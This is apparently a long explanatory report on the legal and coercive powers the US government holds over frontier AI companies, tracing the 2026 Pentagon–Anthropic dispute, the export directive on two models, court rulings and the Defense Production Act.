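# Legal and coercive powers of governments over their own frontier AI companies

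## What a government might demand, and where its powers come from

At a meeting on 24 February 2026, the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave the AI company Anthropic until that Friday to let the military use its models however the military saw fit, according to Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026). Officials threatened that if Anthropic refused, they would invoke the Defense Production Act and use the software anyway. That 1950 statute lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reports that at the same meeting officials also threatened to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Such a declaration is an official finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems, and it can shut the supplier out of contracts.

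The government had thus threatened both to compel Anthropic to supply the military because it was indispensable and to exclude it because it could not be trusted. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called the two threats "inherently contradictory" in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. A government lawyer might answer that an indispensable product can still be a hazard while its maker decides what it will do. Legally, the threats rested on separate statutes with different tests, and officials did not have to choose between them until they took formal action.

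A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models; OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are examples, and most of the others are American too. When such a company refuses to cooperate with Washington, officials turn to a mixed stock of legal powers, nearly all of which Congress wrote with other industries in mind. Some of those powers reach an AI company easily, and others hardly reach it at all. (The US Department of Defense has called itself the Department of War since September 2025. "The Pentagon" means the department under either name.)

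### The four demands

A government might want a frontier AI company to supply its product, to supply it without usage restrictions, to hand over the model itself or the know-how behind it, or to halt a training run or a release.

The most familiar demand is simply that a company supply its models. Anthropic's models run on the military's classified networks, where, according to Amodei, the Pentagon uses them for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. If the company had announced during a war that it would switch the service off, the Pentagon would have needed a power to keep it on. Instead, after the break between them, Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, offered to keep supplying the models at nominal cost for as long as a transition took.

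In February, the Pentagon asked AI companies to supply models without restrictions on how customers may use them, and it would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use". Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *The Compulsion Paradox and the Pentagon-Anthropic Spat*, Lee, Loring and Ryan (2026) present the government's case fairly, although they do not sympathize with it. On that case, the military answers for its conduct to Congress, the courts and its own chain of command, and a software vendor should not use a contract to add itself to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that present models are too unreliable to select and engage targets with no human involved. He also argued that "lawful" is a weak limit on surveillance, because the government may buy detailed records of Americans' movements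 and browsing without a warrant.

The third demand needs a hypothetical example. The Pentagon might order Anthropic to hand over a copy of its model, Claude, so that the government's own contractors could run and retrain it. None of the threats Amodei listed in February went that far.

The government made its fourth demand on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The directive also covered foreigners inside the United States, under the rule that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national there is a "deemed export" to that person's country. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* explains that Anthropic disabled both models for everybody because it could not reliably screen its users by nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends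 Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

A power that works for one of these demands can be useless for another. An export control took two models off the market in an evening, but export controls can't make a company deliver anything. Excluding a company from contracts costs it money but also leaves the Pentagon without the product it wanted, so exclusion can help the Pentagon get that product only while it remains a threat. A production order puts the government first in line for an existing service. It is much less certain that the order also covers a version the company has never made, and Lee and colleagues see a wide legal gap between "sell us your AI" and an order to sell it without its built-in controls.

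### Weights, hosts and restrictions

Some of these limits depend on physical facts as well as on law. A model consists of its weights, which are numbers learned in training and stored in computer files. A large model needs many specialised chips to run, but it can be copied with only storage and a network connection. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model, or alter it by further training, without asking the developer.

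Customers normally never receive the weights. They send requests over a network to machines that the developer or a cloud company operates. The developer can therefore watch how customers use the model, change it quickly or cut a customer off, so a government that buys access in this way depends on the company's continued cooperation. The developer presumably has less control on an isolated classified network, since it cannot see the traffic from outside. If the government had a copy of the weights and enough chips, it would hardly need the company, at least until the model went out of date.

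Cloud companies rent out the data centres that run models, so the government can direct an order at them as well as at the developer. The host can stop serving a model without the developer's agreement, and it stores the model's files on its machines, though encryption may keep it from reading them. In June, Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to check whether any provider was still routing requests to the suspended models through managed services or secondary platforms, which suggests that customers can reach one model by several routes. The host may also have conflicting interests. Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud providers, has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Amazon's researchers found the flaw in Fable 5 that prompted the June directive.

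What it would take to remove a usage restriction depends on its form. It may be a clause in a contract, software around the model (such as a filter that blocks certain requests or a system that monitors for abuse), or a refusal that the developer trained into the model itself. Lee and colleagues stress training. They argue that safety in a system like Claude is "architectural", and that stripping it out produces a different system whose behaviour nobody can predict. This seems too strong as a general claim. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the same underlying model as Fable 5 with certain safeguards lifted, and Lee and colleagues mention Claude Gov, a version that the company tuned for national-security customers with fewer restrictions than the civilian one. Anthropic has evidently chosen to loosen some restrictions without wrecking the product.

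The argument is stronger for restrictions that come from training than for those set by contracts or filters. The company can drop a contract clause by signing an amendment, and whoever runs the servers can turn off a filter. Retraining requires either the weights or the company's own researchers, and a court that ordered unwilling researchers to retrain a model would have trouble telling whether poor results came from a lack of effort or from the difficulty of the task.

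### Where the power comes from

These powers come mainly from statutes. Congress authorises the president or an agency to act, usually on conditions such as a written finding or a notice, and sets penalties for disobedience. The June directive relied on statutory powers. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that the letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned of criminal and civil penalties. Statutory powers are limited by their text, and a company can challenge an order that goes beyond it. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that Lutnick's letter relied on authorities never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially those that users reach only over a network.

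The president also has some authority directly from the Constitution, as commander in chief and head of the executive branch. The extent of that authority has long been disputed, but on its own it is a weak legal basis for commandeering a company at home. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court refused to let President Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War without a statute authorizing it. Anthropic's lawyers relied on that case when they sued in March.

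The government needs much less legal authority when it acts as a customer. It can decline to buy, and Amodei himself called the choice of contractors the Pentagon's prerogative. Dean Ball, who drafted the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and later became a fierce critic of the designation, did not dispute that the government could stop contracting with Anthropic or even insist on removing Claude from its supply chain. He objected to the government going beyond cancelling a contract to destroying a company. Losing one customer does less harm to a company that has many others. Anthropic had recently raised money at a valuation of $965 billion when the June directive arrived, and a company of that size can probably do without one buyer. Herrera and Nolan called the export controls an existential threat, and those affected every customer at once.

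Governments can also put pressure on companies more indirectly, by controlling their inputs. Frontier companies need advanced chips, electricity and scarce researchers, many of whom are foreign, and governments license or ration access to all of these. Visas are the clearest example for an American company, since export rules on chips mainly affect the data centres it builds or rents abroad. The June directive also worked partly in this way, by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

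Finally, a government that controls a company's board does not need to issue orders, because it can have management supply, alter or shelve the model. A minority stake gives it little more than influence, so to gain control it must buy or seize the company. If it seizes private property, the Fifth Amendment requires it to pay just compensation.

### Orders, threats and promises

A legal order invokes some authority, binds the company that receives it, and gives the company something to challenge in court. A threat is only a warning that an order may follow, but one can quickly lead to the other, as happened on 12 June. Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, relaying Politico, says the White House spent much of that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A 90-minute deadline followed, and then Lutnick's letter. Officials quoted in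 IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* described export controls as "a last resort" after hours of begging, while a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the warning came out of nowhere. Both accounts can be true, because a few hours of phone calls may have seemed patient to the White House and sudden to Anthropic.

A government can sometimes get what it wants from a company with a request. Some weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company from an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic quickly did so, according to a source close to the company. A company that expects an order may well comply with a request, which leaves no order for a court to review.

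A voluntary commitment differs from both because a company can break it without breaking the law. The leading example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump, who signed it with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia, called it "morally binding". The signatories undertake to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and unintended intrusion into other systems, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised part of these terms as "police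 yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method.

Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the ceremony but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. Their companies are subject to the same legal powers as the signatories. The accord could still matter later, because its measures may enter laws or regulations, and an official could cite a signatory's broken public promise as grounds for using some other power against it. Other arrangements are harder to classify. In August the White House met the leading AI companies to clear up confusion over how it regulates frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the rules remained private, so outsiders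 can hardly tell whether they are binding.

### Three times

Three intervals help in comparing the powers: the time from the government's decision to its order, from the order to its effect on the company, and from the order to the first court ruling.

In June the first interval was about a day. Amazon's chief executive spoke to the treasury secretary about Fable 5 on Thursday 11 June, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) dates the directive's arrival to 5:21 p.m. on Friday. The preparation may have taken longer, since Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before the launch. The second interval was under five hours, since both models were offline by 10 p.m. on Friday. The third never ended, because Anthropic negotiated and the Commerce Department lifted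 the controls on 30 June, eighteen days after the order, before any court had ruled on them.

Bullock thought the directive stood on "very shaky legal ground". Even if he was right, Anthropic had to choose that Friday evening between obeying and risking criminal penalties. An emergency application to a court takes days or weeks, and customers move to rivals in the meantime. Anthropic had also confidentially filed for a stock-market listing on 1 June, which made it a bad time for an open-ended fight. A later victory would not have brought those customers back, and the usual suit against a federal agency ends with the order set aside and no damages paid. The government, meanwhile, gained a commitment from the company. Lutnick lifted the ban on Fable 5 after Anthropic had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks", according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy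 its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The legal question stayed open. A government can get what it wants from an order that would lose in court if the order harms the company before a judge can rule.

Officials can also argue that litigation takes too long. If the flaw in Fable 5 really did make serious cyberattacks possible, leaving the model online during a month of litigation could have caused damage that no judgment would repair, and emergency powers exist for such cases. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw.

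Whether delay helps the government depends on what it demands. A company can take a model offline in an evening. Retraining one to drop its restrictions takes longer and needs the company's own staff, who can work slowly while the case is in court. Exclusion from contracts falls somewhere between, because agencies and contractors need time to replace the product. Anthropic received the Pentagon's designation letter on 4 March, five days after Hegseth had announced the decision on social media, and sued on 9 March. By 8 April, two federal courts had ruled in opposite directions on the company's requests for emergency relief. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026) gives that date for an appeals court's refusal to suspend the designation.

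## How courts judge national-security actions against companies

Anthropic had to fight in two courts because the Pentagon had invoked two supply-chain statutes, as Lawfare explained in its coverage of one of the hearings. Each statute sends legal challenges to a different court, so the statute the government chooses determines who hears a company's case, what evidence they see and how soon they can suspend the order.

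### Routes into court

A company usually challenges a national-security action by suing under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), under which courts set aside agency action that is unlawful, arbitrary or procedurally defective. Once the agency has made a final decision, the company files in a federal district court, where a single judge hears the case. The company can't win damages in this suit, because the APA waives the government's immunity from suit only for other remedies.

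The judge normally works from the file that the agency assembled to justify its decision, so a poor file weakens the agency's case. In the California case, the only rationale in the file was a four-page memorandum, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A company that also brings constitutional claims can add its own evidence. For example, the court took its account of what Hegseth threatened on 24 February from a declaration supplied by Anthropic.

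Some statutes replace this suit with a petition to an appeals court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), one of the two statutes at issue in Anthropic's dispute, gives a company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Three judges then decide the case without a trial, based on written briefs and an oral argument.

A company can also claim that an official acted without authority, or "ultra vires". It needs this claim mainly against the president, who is not an "agency" under the APA, and against agencies whose actions Congress has exempted from the APA, as it largely has for export controls. Such claims rarely succeed. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court allowed them only when an agency acts entirely outside its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute, and compared them to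 a Hail Mary pass. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, ruled for Anthropic on nearly everything in August but rejected its ultra vires claim.

### Stays and injunctions

Final judgments take months, so the company first asks for an order suspending the government's action in the meantime. A district court can issue a preliminary injunction. Under *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the company must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of harms favours it, and that the injunction serves the public interest. An appeals court reviewing an agency's decision can issue a stay under almost the same test, set out in *Nken v. Holder* (2009). When the government is the opponent, courts consider the harm to the government and the public interest as a single factor.

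*Winter* itself shows how that question can decide a security case. Environmental groups had persuaded lower courts to restrict the Navy's sonar training off California because it harmed whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions the Navy had contested, without deciding whether the Navy had broken the law. The Court said the need to train sailors realistically outweighed any irreparable injury to the animals.

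When a company asks a court to suspend an order, it usually points to lost money and customers, while the government points to danger to soldiers or the public. Officials describe that danger in sworn statements that nobody has yet tested, and few judges want to be responsible if the officials turn out to be right. So even a company that reaches a judge in time may fail to get a legally doubtful order suspended.

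On 8 April 2026 the D.C. Circuit refused to stay the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges thought the company likely to "suffer some irreparable harm". But they weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", as quoted in MLex's *Anthropic denied emergency stay of DoD supply chain risk designation* (2026), against judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active military conflict. According to MeriTalk, they also found that Anthropic had not shown that the designation had chilled its speech while the case was pending. The court promised to expedite the case. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists argument on 19 May and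 judgment on 25 September, 170 days after the refusal.

In California, Judge Lin had granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, seventeen days after Anthropic sued. It restored the situation that existed before 27 February and left the Pentagon free to replace Claude with another supplier's product by any lawful means. The government appealed but never asked for an emergency stay. Such an injunction places little burden on the government, because the military doesn't have to keep using a product it distrusts. A company probably improves its chances by asking for no more than that.

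### Jackson's three categories

To predict who will win, a judge has to ask where the official's power came from. For presidential action, courts usually start with Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion in *Youngstown*, the 1952 steel seizure case. The opinion sorts presidential acts by whether Congress authorized them, opposed them or was silent.

If Congress has authorised the act, expressly or by implication, the president has his own authority plus everything Congress can delegate. A challenger must then, in effect, show that the federal government as a whole lacks the power. If Congress has neither granted nor denied authority, the president must rely on his own powers. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend more on events than on theory. If the president acts against the will of Congress, his power is "at its lowest ebb", and he can win only on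 a matter the Constitution puts beyond Congress's control.

An order giving the military priority access to an AI service falls in the strongest category if a statute covers that service. An order to hand over model weights, with no statute behind it, would fall in the zone of twilight at best. If the president skips steps that Congress has required, such as a written finding or notice to the company, the company will argue that he has defied Congress. Just Security's *The War on Anthropic* notes that President Trump cited no authority when he told every agency on 27 February to stop using Anthropic's technology. That may not have mattered much for the agencies' own purchases, which the president manages anyway, but it would matter a great deal for an order addressed to the company.

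A judge must decide what the statute means before choosing one of Jackson's categories. The choice therefore depends mostly on ordinary statutory interpretation and on whose interpretation counts.

### What judges leave to the executive

In national-security cases, a judge might defer to officials on what a statute means, on what the facts are, or on the whole decision, and the law differs for each kind of deference.

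From 1984, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. If they find that Congress gave the agency discretion, often through words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", they check only that the agency stayed within the limits of that discretion and reasoned sensibly. The two supply-chain statutes contain both kinds of language. Judges decide for themselves whether an American company can be an "adversary", but officials have much more room to decide whether a less intrusive measure was "reasonably available".

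The government can still win without *Chevron* deference. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the court interpreted FASCSA for itself in September and upheld the designation because it found that the ordinary meaning of "manipulate" covered how Anthropic had trained restrictions into Claude.

The executive does much better in court on questions of fact and prediction. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), an American group wanted to teach a Kurdish and a Tamil organisation, both of which the government had listed as terrorist, how to pursue their aims peacefully. The government said that even this training would help terrorism, because it could free resources for violence and lend the groups legitimacy. The Supreme Court accepted that judgment without demanding hard proof, reasoning that officials trying to prevent future harm must often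 act on incomplete information. It added that security concerns do not relieve judges of their duty to decide.

In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), the Supreme Court reviewed restrictions on entry from several countries, most of them with Muslim majorities, which President Trump had imposed after making hostile remarks about Muslims. Five justices upheld the restrictions because a security purpose unrelated to religious hostility could reasonably explain them. The government will want that standard in an AI case because it makes officials' angry posts nearly irrelevant. The company will reply that the case concerned foreigners seeking to enter the country, over whom presidents have unusually wide power. It can also cite *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), in which the Court rejected the official reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived.

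Judges will not review some decisions at all. The APA excludes matters that the law commits to an agency's discretion, and since *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) courts have mostly stayed out of disputes over who deserves a security clearance. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), however, the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee pursue his constitutional claims even though the statute governing his dismissal barred review under the APA. At the May hearing, two of the three D.C. Circuit judges wondered whether they could legally second-guess Hegseth's assessment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The panel eventually did examine the statutory and constitutional limits on his authority, and found that he had stayed within them.

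The case for deferring to officials on facts is that judges see little intelligence, can't test a model themselves and aren't held responsible for an attack or a failed operation. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) agrees that the words "national security" can't end judicial review. But he argues that the August judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a critical system. A company can reply that it does no harm for judges to check whether officials believed their own assessment. For example, Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating for Anthropic's product after declaring it a danger.

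### *Learning Resources v. Trump*

The most important recent ruling on emergency powers is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided on 20 February 2026, a week before the break with Anthropic. The court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) does not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Under IEEPA, a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can "regulate" the "importation" of property in which foreigners have an interest. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and set duties of at least 10 per cent on imports from every trading partner. At one point the total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent.

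The vote was six to three. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for himself and Justices Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett and Jackson, while Justices Thomas, Alito and Kavanaugh dissented. SCOTUSblog's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump (Tariffs)* gives the same count. (The businesses that gave the case its name had sued in the wrong court, so the justices ordered their suit dismissed and affirmed the judgment in a companion case.)

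All six justices in the majority agreed that the text of IEEPA does not authorize tariffs. The statute lists nine verbs, including "block", "regulate", "compel" and "prohibit", and none of them refers to taxing. When Congress lets a president impose tariffs, it uses words like "duty" and adds caps, time limits or investigations. IEEPA also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so reading "regulate" to include taxing would make the statute partly unconstitutional. The government argued that a president who may ban imports may also take the milder step of taxing them. Roberts answered that a tariff, however mild, differs in kind from a ban because it raises revenue.

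Government lawyers may well make the same argument about AI, that if a statute lets the president prohibit a model's release, it also permits the lesser step of making the company change the model. After *Learning Resources*, they would have to show that compelled retraining is a milder form of prohibition, but it looks more like a different kind of act.

Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, the rule that the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for a power of great economic or political importance. Only Gorsuch and Barrett joined this part of his reasoning, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains. Earlier majorities had used the doctrine to stop the cancellation of $430 billion of student debt and a vaccine mandate for 84 million workers. Roberts stressed that no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA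 in its half century, and that the stakes were far larger than in those cases. The government itself cited $4 trillion in deficit reduction and international deals worth up to $15 trillion.

Justice Kagan, joined by Sotomayor and Jackson, thought the doctrine unnecessary because ordinary interpretation gave the same answer. Jackson wrote separately that the committee reports on IEEPA also supported that answer. Kavanaugh, joined by Thomas and Alito, thought that the statute plainly covered tariffs and that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. According to the Federalist Society's summary, Thomas also argued separately that Congress may freely delegate its power over foreign commerce. Six justices accept that the doctrine exists, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett applied it to the tariffs. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a blog by law professors, counted four opinions that embrace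 the doctrine, each in a different way.

Roberts wrote that the major questions doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes. He repeated Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that dozens of IEEPA emergencies remain in force, including one from the Iranian hostage crisis. Only three justices endorsed this passage, but a majority had already rejected much the same argument for an exception in the student-debt case, *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023).

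His answer on foreign affairs was narrower. He accepted that presidents have some independent power abroad and that Congress may intend to give them flexibility there. But he wrote that an exception made little sense for tariffs, because the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress alone. He did not say how to treat other powers that touch foreign affairs. The Volokh Conspiracy's *How Should The Non-Delegation Doctrine and the Major Question Doctrine Apply* (2026) argues that neither he nor Gorsuch fully answered the dissenters on this point. Lawfare warns that the lack of a majority for the doctrine affects what the decision means for every later case.

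### Would the major questions doctrine stop an order to an AI company?

If the government ordered a company to retrain a model without its safety restrictions, the company could argue that the power is of great importance, that no official has used the statute this way before, that the text does not clearly grant the power, and that security measures get no exemption. If all four claims are right, the order fails, but the government can contest each one.

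The government would argue that an order to one company is too small to trigger the doctrine, whose leading cases involved whole industries or tens of millions of people. Anthropic feared that the full range of measures against it would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", which is a lot for one company but only around the bottom of the range in those cases. The company's best reply is that courts should consider the full power the government claims. Roberts did this when he counted everything the government's reading of IEEPA would permit, including tariffs on any product from any country. By the same approach, a court would consider that a reading allowing officials to redesign one model would allow them to redesign any model.

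The novelty of an order is only limited evidence that a statute doesn't authorize it. The first order to an AI company under any old statute is bound to be new, and Congress writes emergency laws broadly because it can't foresee what they will have to cover. Novelty counted against the tariffs because presidents had used IEEPA regularly for decades to do other kinds of things. By that measure, an order to supply an existing AI service ahead of other customers is an old kind of order applied to a new product. It would be hard to say the same of an order to make a product that the company has never offered.

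The doctrine does not block an action that a statute clearly authorises. Roberts distinguished a 1962 trade law that lets the president take such action "as he deems necessary" to adjust imports, and the Court had earlier read that law to allow licence fees. A statute worded that broadly might also support an AI order, while one that only lists "services" leaves room for argument about what the service is.

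The company's argument is weakest in claiming that security measures are not exempt from the doctrine. Three justices would exempt them, at least where foreign affairs are involved, three declined to rely on the doctrine, and the three who applied it drew on the special status of taxation. The government can argue that equipping the armed forces, unlike taxation, belongs partly to the president as commander in chief. The company can answer that an order to an American firm about a product made in America is domestic regulation, whatever its purpose, and that the steel mills were also making material for a war.

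A sensible lawyer would therefore argue from the text first and use the doctrine as a fallback. The two arguments may differ little in practice. Gorsuch complained that Kagan's group had read broad statutes generously in earlier cases but IEEPA narrowly in this one, and that their use of "context" closely resembled the doctrine they declined to apply. If he is right, more than three justices will be suspicious of an unprecedented claim of power, whether or not they all invoke the doctrine.

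### Retaliation for speech

An order that a statute authorizes can still violate the First Amendment if officials issued it to punish speech. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California applied a test that requires the company to show that it engaged in protected activity, that the government's response would "chill a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing, and that the activity was a substantial motivating factor in the response. If the company shows this, the government must prove that it would have done the same thing without the speech, not just that it lawfully could have.

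Causation is hard to establish in a contract dispute because the company refuses the government's terms and publicly explains its refusal at about the same time. The Pentagon argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in silence. This is a serious argument, because if a press statement could turn a commercial refusal into protected speech, any vendor could avoid consequences for refusing by speaking to the press. Judge Lin relied on the timing of the sanctions, which followed one day after Amodei's public statement, and on the many official references to the company's rhetoric and ideology. The D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's free-speech claim against the other designation, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

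The government also has latitude as a customer in how it responds to speech. When the speech comes from its employees or contractors, courts use the test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), which weighs the value of the speech against the government's interest in running its services efficiently. Judge Lin declined to make this her main test because the Pentagon had done much more than end a contract, but she thought Anthropic would win under it too.

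Officials can also hurt a company through the firms it depends on. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the gun-rights group alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had pressed insurers and banks to cut ties with it because of its advocacy, and had offered the insurer Lloyd's leniency over unrelated violations if it cooperated. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this, if true, would violate the First Amendment. A regulator may criticise a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but may not convey a threat of government action in order to suppress the group's speech. To identify such a threat, judges look at the official's powers over the firm she contacted, her wording and how the firm understood it. For an AI company, the firms contacted would likely be cloud hosts, investors and defence contractors. A private call from an official to a cloud provider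 could violate the rule in *Vullo* even without a formal order, but the AI company would have to learn of the call before it could challenge it.

### Notice before or after the action

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking away liberty or property without due process. A company has no property right in contracts it has not yet won, but it may have a protected liberty interest when officials brand it untrustworthy and shut it out of a line of business. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had such an interest.

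Courts must also decide whether the government had to hear the company before acting or could do so afterwards. They usually apply the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), a case about disability benefits. They weigh the private interest at stake, the risk of a mistake and how far extra procedure would reduce it, and the government's interest, including any harm from delay. The government must normally give notice before acting, but an emergency can justify acting at once and hearing the company promptly afterwards. Security cases can also involve secret evidence. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit required the government to show a Chinese-owned company the unclassified evidence against it, but not the classified evidence.

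Hegseth made a formal finding of urgency under FASCSA, and the D.C. Circuit rejected Anthropic's due-process claim in that case. Judge Lin, ruling under the other statute, found no urgency that justified skipping notice. Her judgment also describes an error that a few days' notice might have corrected before the designation took effect. The Pentagon's memorandum had relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models after delivery, which the government later abandoned because the company had no such access. Giving notice is riskier when the danger is a flaw in a model already on the market, which is what officials believed they faced in June.

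## Orders to supply and to report: the Defense Production Act

The Pentagon never carried out its February threat to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) against Anthropic. After the Friday deadline passed, Hegseth announced a supply-chain-risk designation instead, and no court has had to decide what he could have ordered under the Act. The day after the threat, Rozenshtein (2026), who teaches law at the University of Minnesota, argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that the government's power under the Act depends on exactly what it demands, because some possible orders would rest on settled law and others on provisions that hardly anyone has tested.

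The Act began in 1950 with seven titles, of which three survive, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the government give companies orders. Title III lets it offer loans, purchases and subsidies, which companies can refuse. Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to demand information. In *The Defense Production Act* (2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Grabow argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool of economic intervention. He mainly criticizes subsidies, but the elastic definition of national defence he objects to also applies to Title I.

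### Priorities and allocations

Section 101, the core of Title I, gives the president two powers. One, the priorities power, lets him require a company to perform a contract that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" ahead of all its other contracts. To secure that priority, he can also make the company accept the contract, provided he finds it capable of doing the work. A military AI contract clearly meets the Act's definition of national defence, which covers military programmes, energy, homeland security, space and critical infrastructure. Congress excluded employment contracts, so the president can't order a company's engineers to stay and do the work.

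The allocation power lets the president direct where materials, services and facilities go, "upon such conditions" as he thinks national defence requires. A priority order requires a company to fill the army's order first, while an allocation sets how much each customer gets. During the Korean War the government used allocation to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian factories.

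Before he controls the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that defence needs can't be met in another way without seriously disrupting civilian supply. Section 101(b) requires these findings only for such market-wide controls, although the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes them as a condition for any use of Title I. The president wouldn't need them for an order that took part of one company's output for the Pentagon, but he probably would for one that rationed advanced AI among all American users, if a court counted an AI service as a "material".

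The Commerce Department's regulations make the allocation power narrower than the statute does. Its 2014 rules let it allocate only when priority orders can't secure enough supply, or when they would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the civilian economy. It must also spread the burden fairly among suppliers. An allocation order against Anthropic alone would be hard to justify under those rules unless officials could show that no other company's model would do, though they could also amend the rules.

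A company must "accept and comply with" an allocation order once a Commerce official has signed it, according to the eCFR's *Mandatory acceptance of an allocation order*. The order can require the company to cut production of something or divert its facilities to another purpose. The government might therefore tell a developer to move a data centre from training a new model to running an existing one for the military. This would delay the training run without an order to halt it.

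### How a rated order works

Presidents have delegated these powers. Under a 2012 executive order, the Commerce Department sets priorities for most industrial goods and services, using a rating system described in part 700 of its regulations. Commerce lets the Pentagon place rated orders, which a company must accept and fill ahead of other customers' orders. The Pentagon places roughly 300,000 rated orders a year, and a contracting officer can issue one without involving the White House.

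A rated order carries a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the supplier must follow the regulation. Most rated orders are rated "DO". Orders for a few programmes of the highest urgency are rated "DX" and go ahead of DO orders, and both go ahead of unrated orders. The supplier must pass the rating on to its own suppliers. If Anthropic needed more computing power to fill a rated order for Claude, it would have to place a rated order with Amazon or another cloud company, which would have to make its commercial customers wait.

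Under the 2014 version of the rules, a company had fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order and ten for a DX order. If the Pentagon had sent Anthropic a DO order on 24 February instead of a threat with a Friday deadline, the company would have had until 17 March to respond on that schedule. Emergency preparedness orders can require a much faster answer. Under the 2014 rules, the limit could be as short as six hours from receipt once a disaster had happened, and the July 2024 text of the Code of Federal Regulations still let each such order set its own time limit, subject to a minimum. A dispute over contract terms probably wouldn't count as a disaster, but a flaw in a model that exposed hospitals or power grids to attack might.

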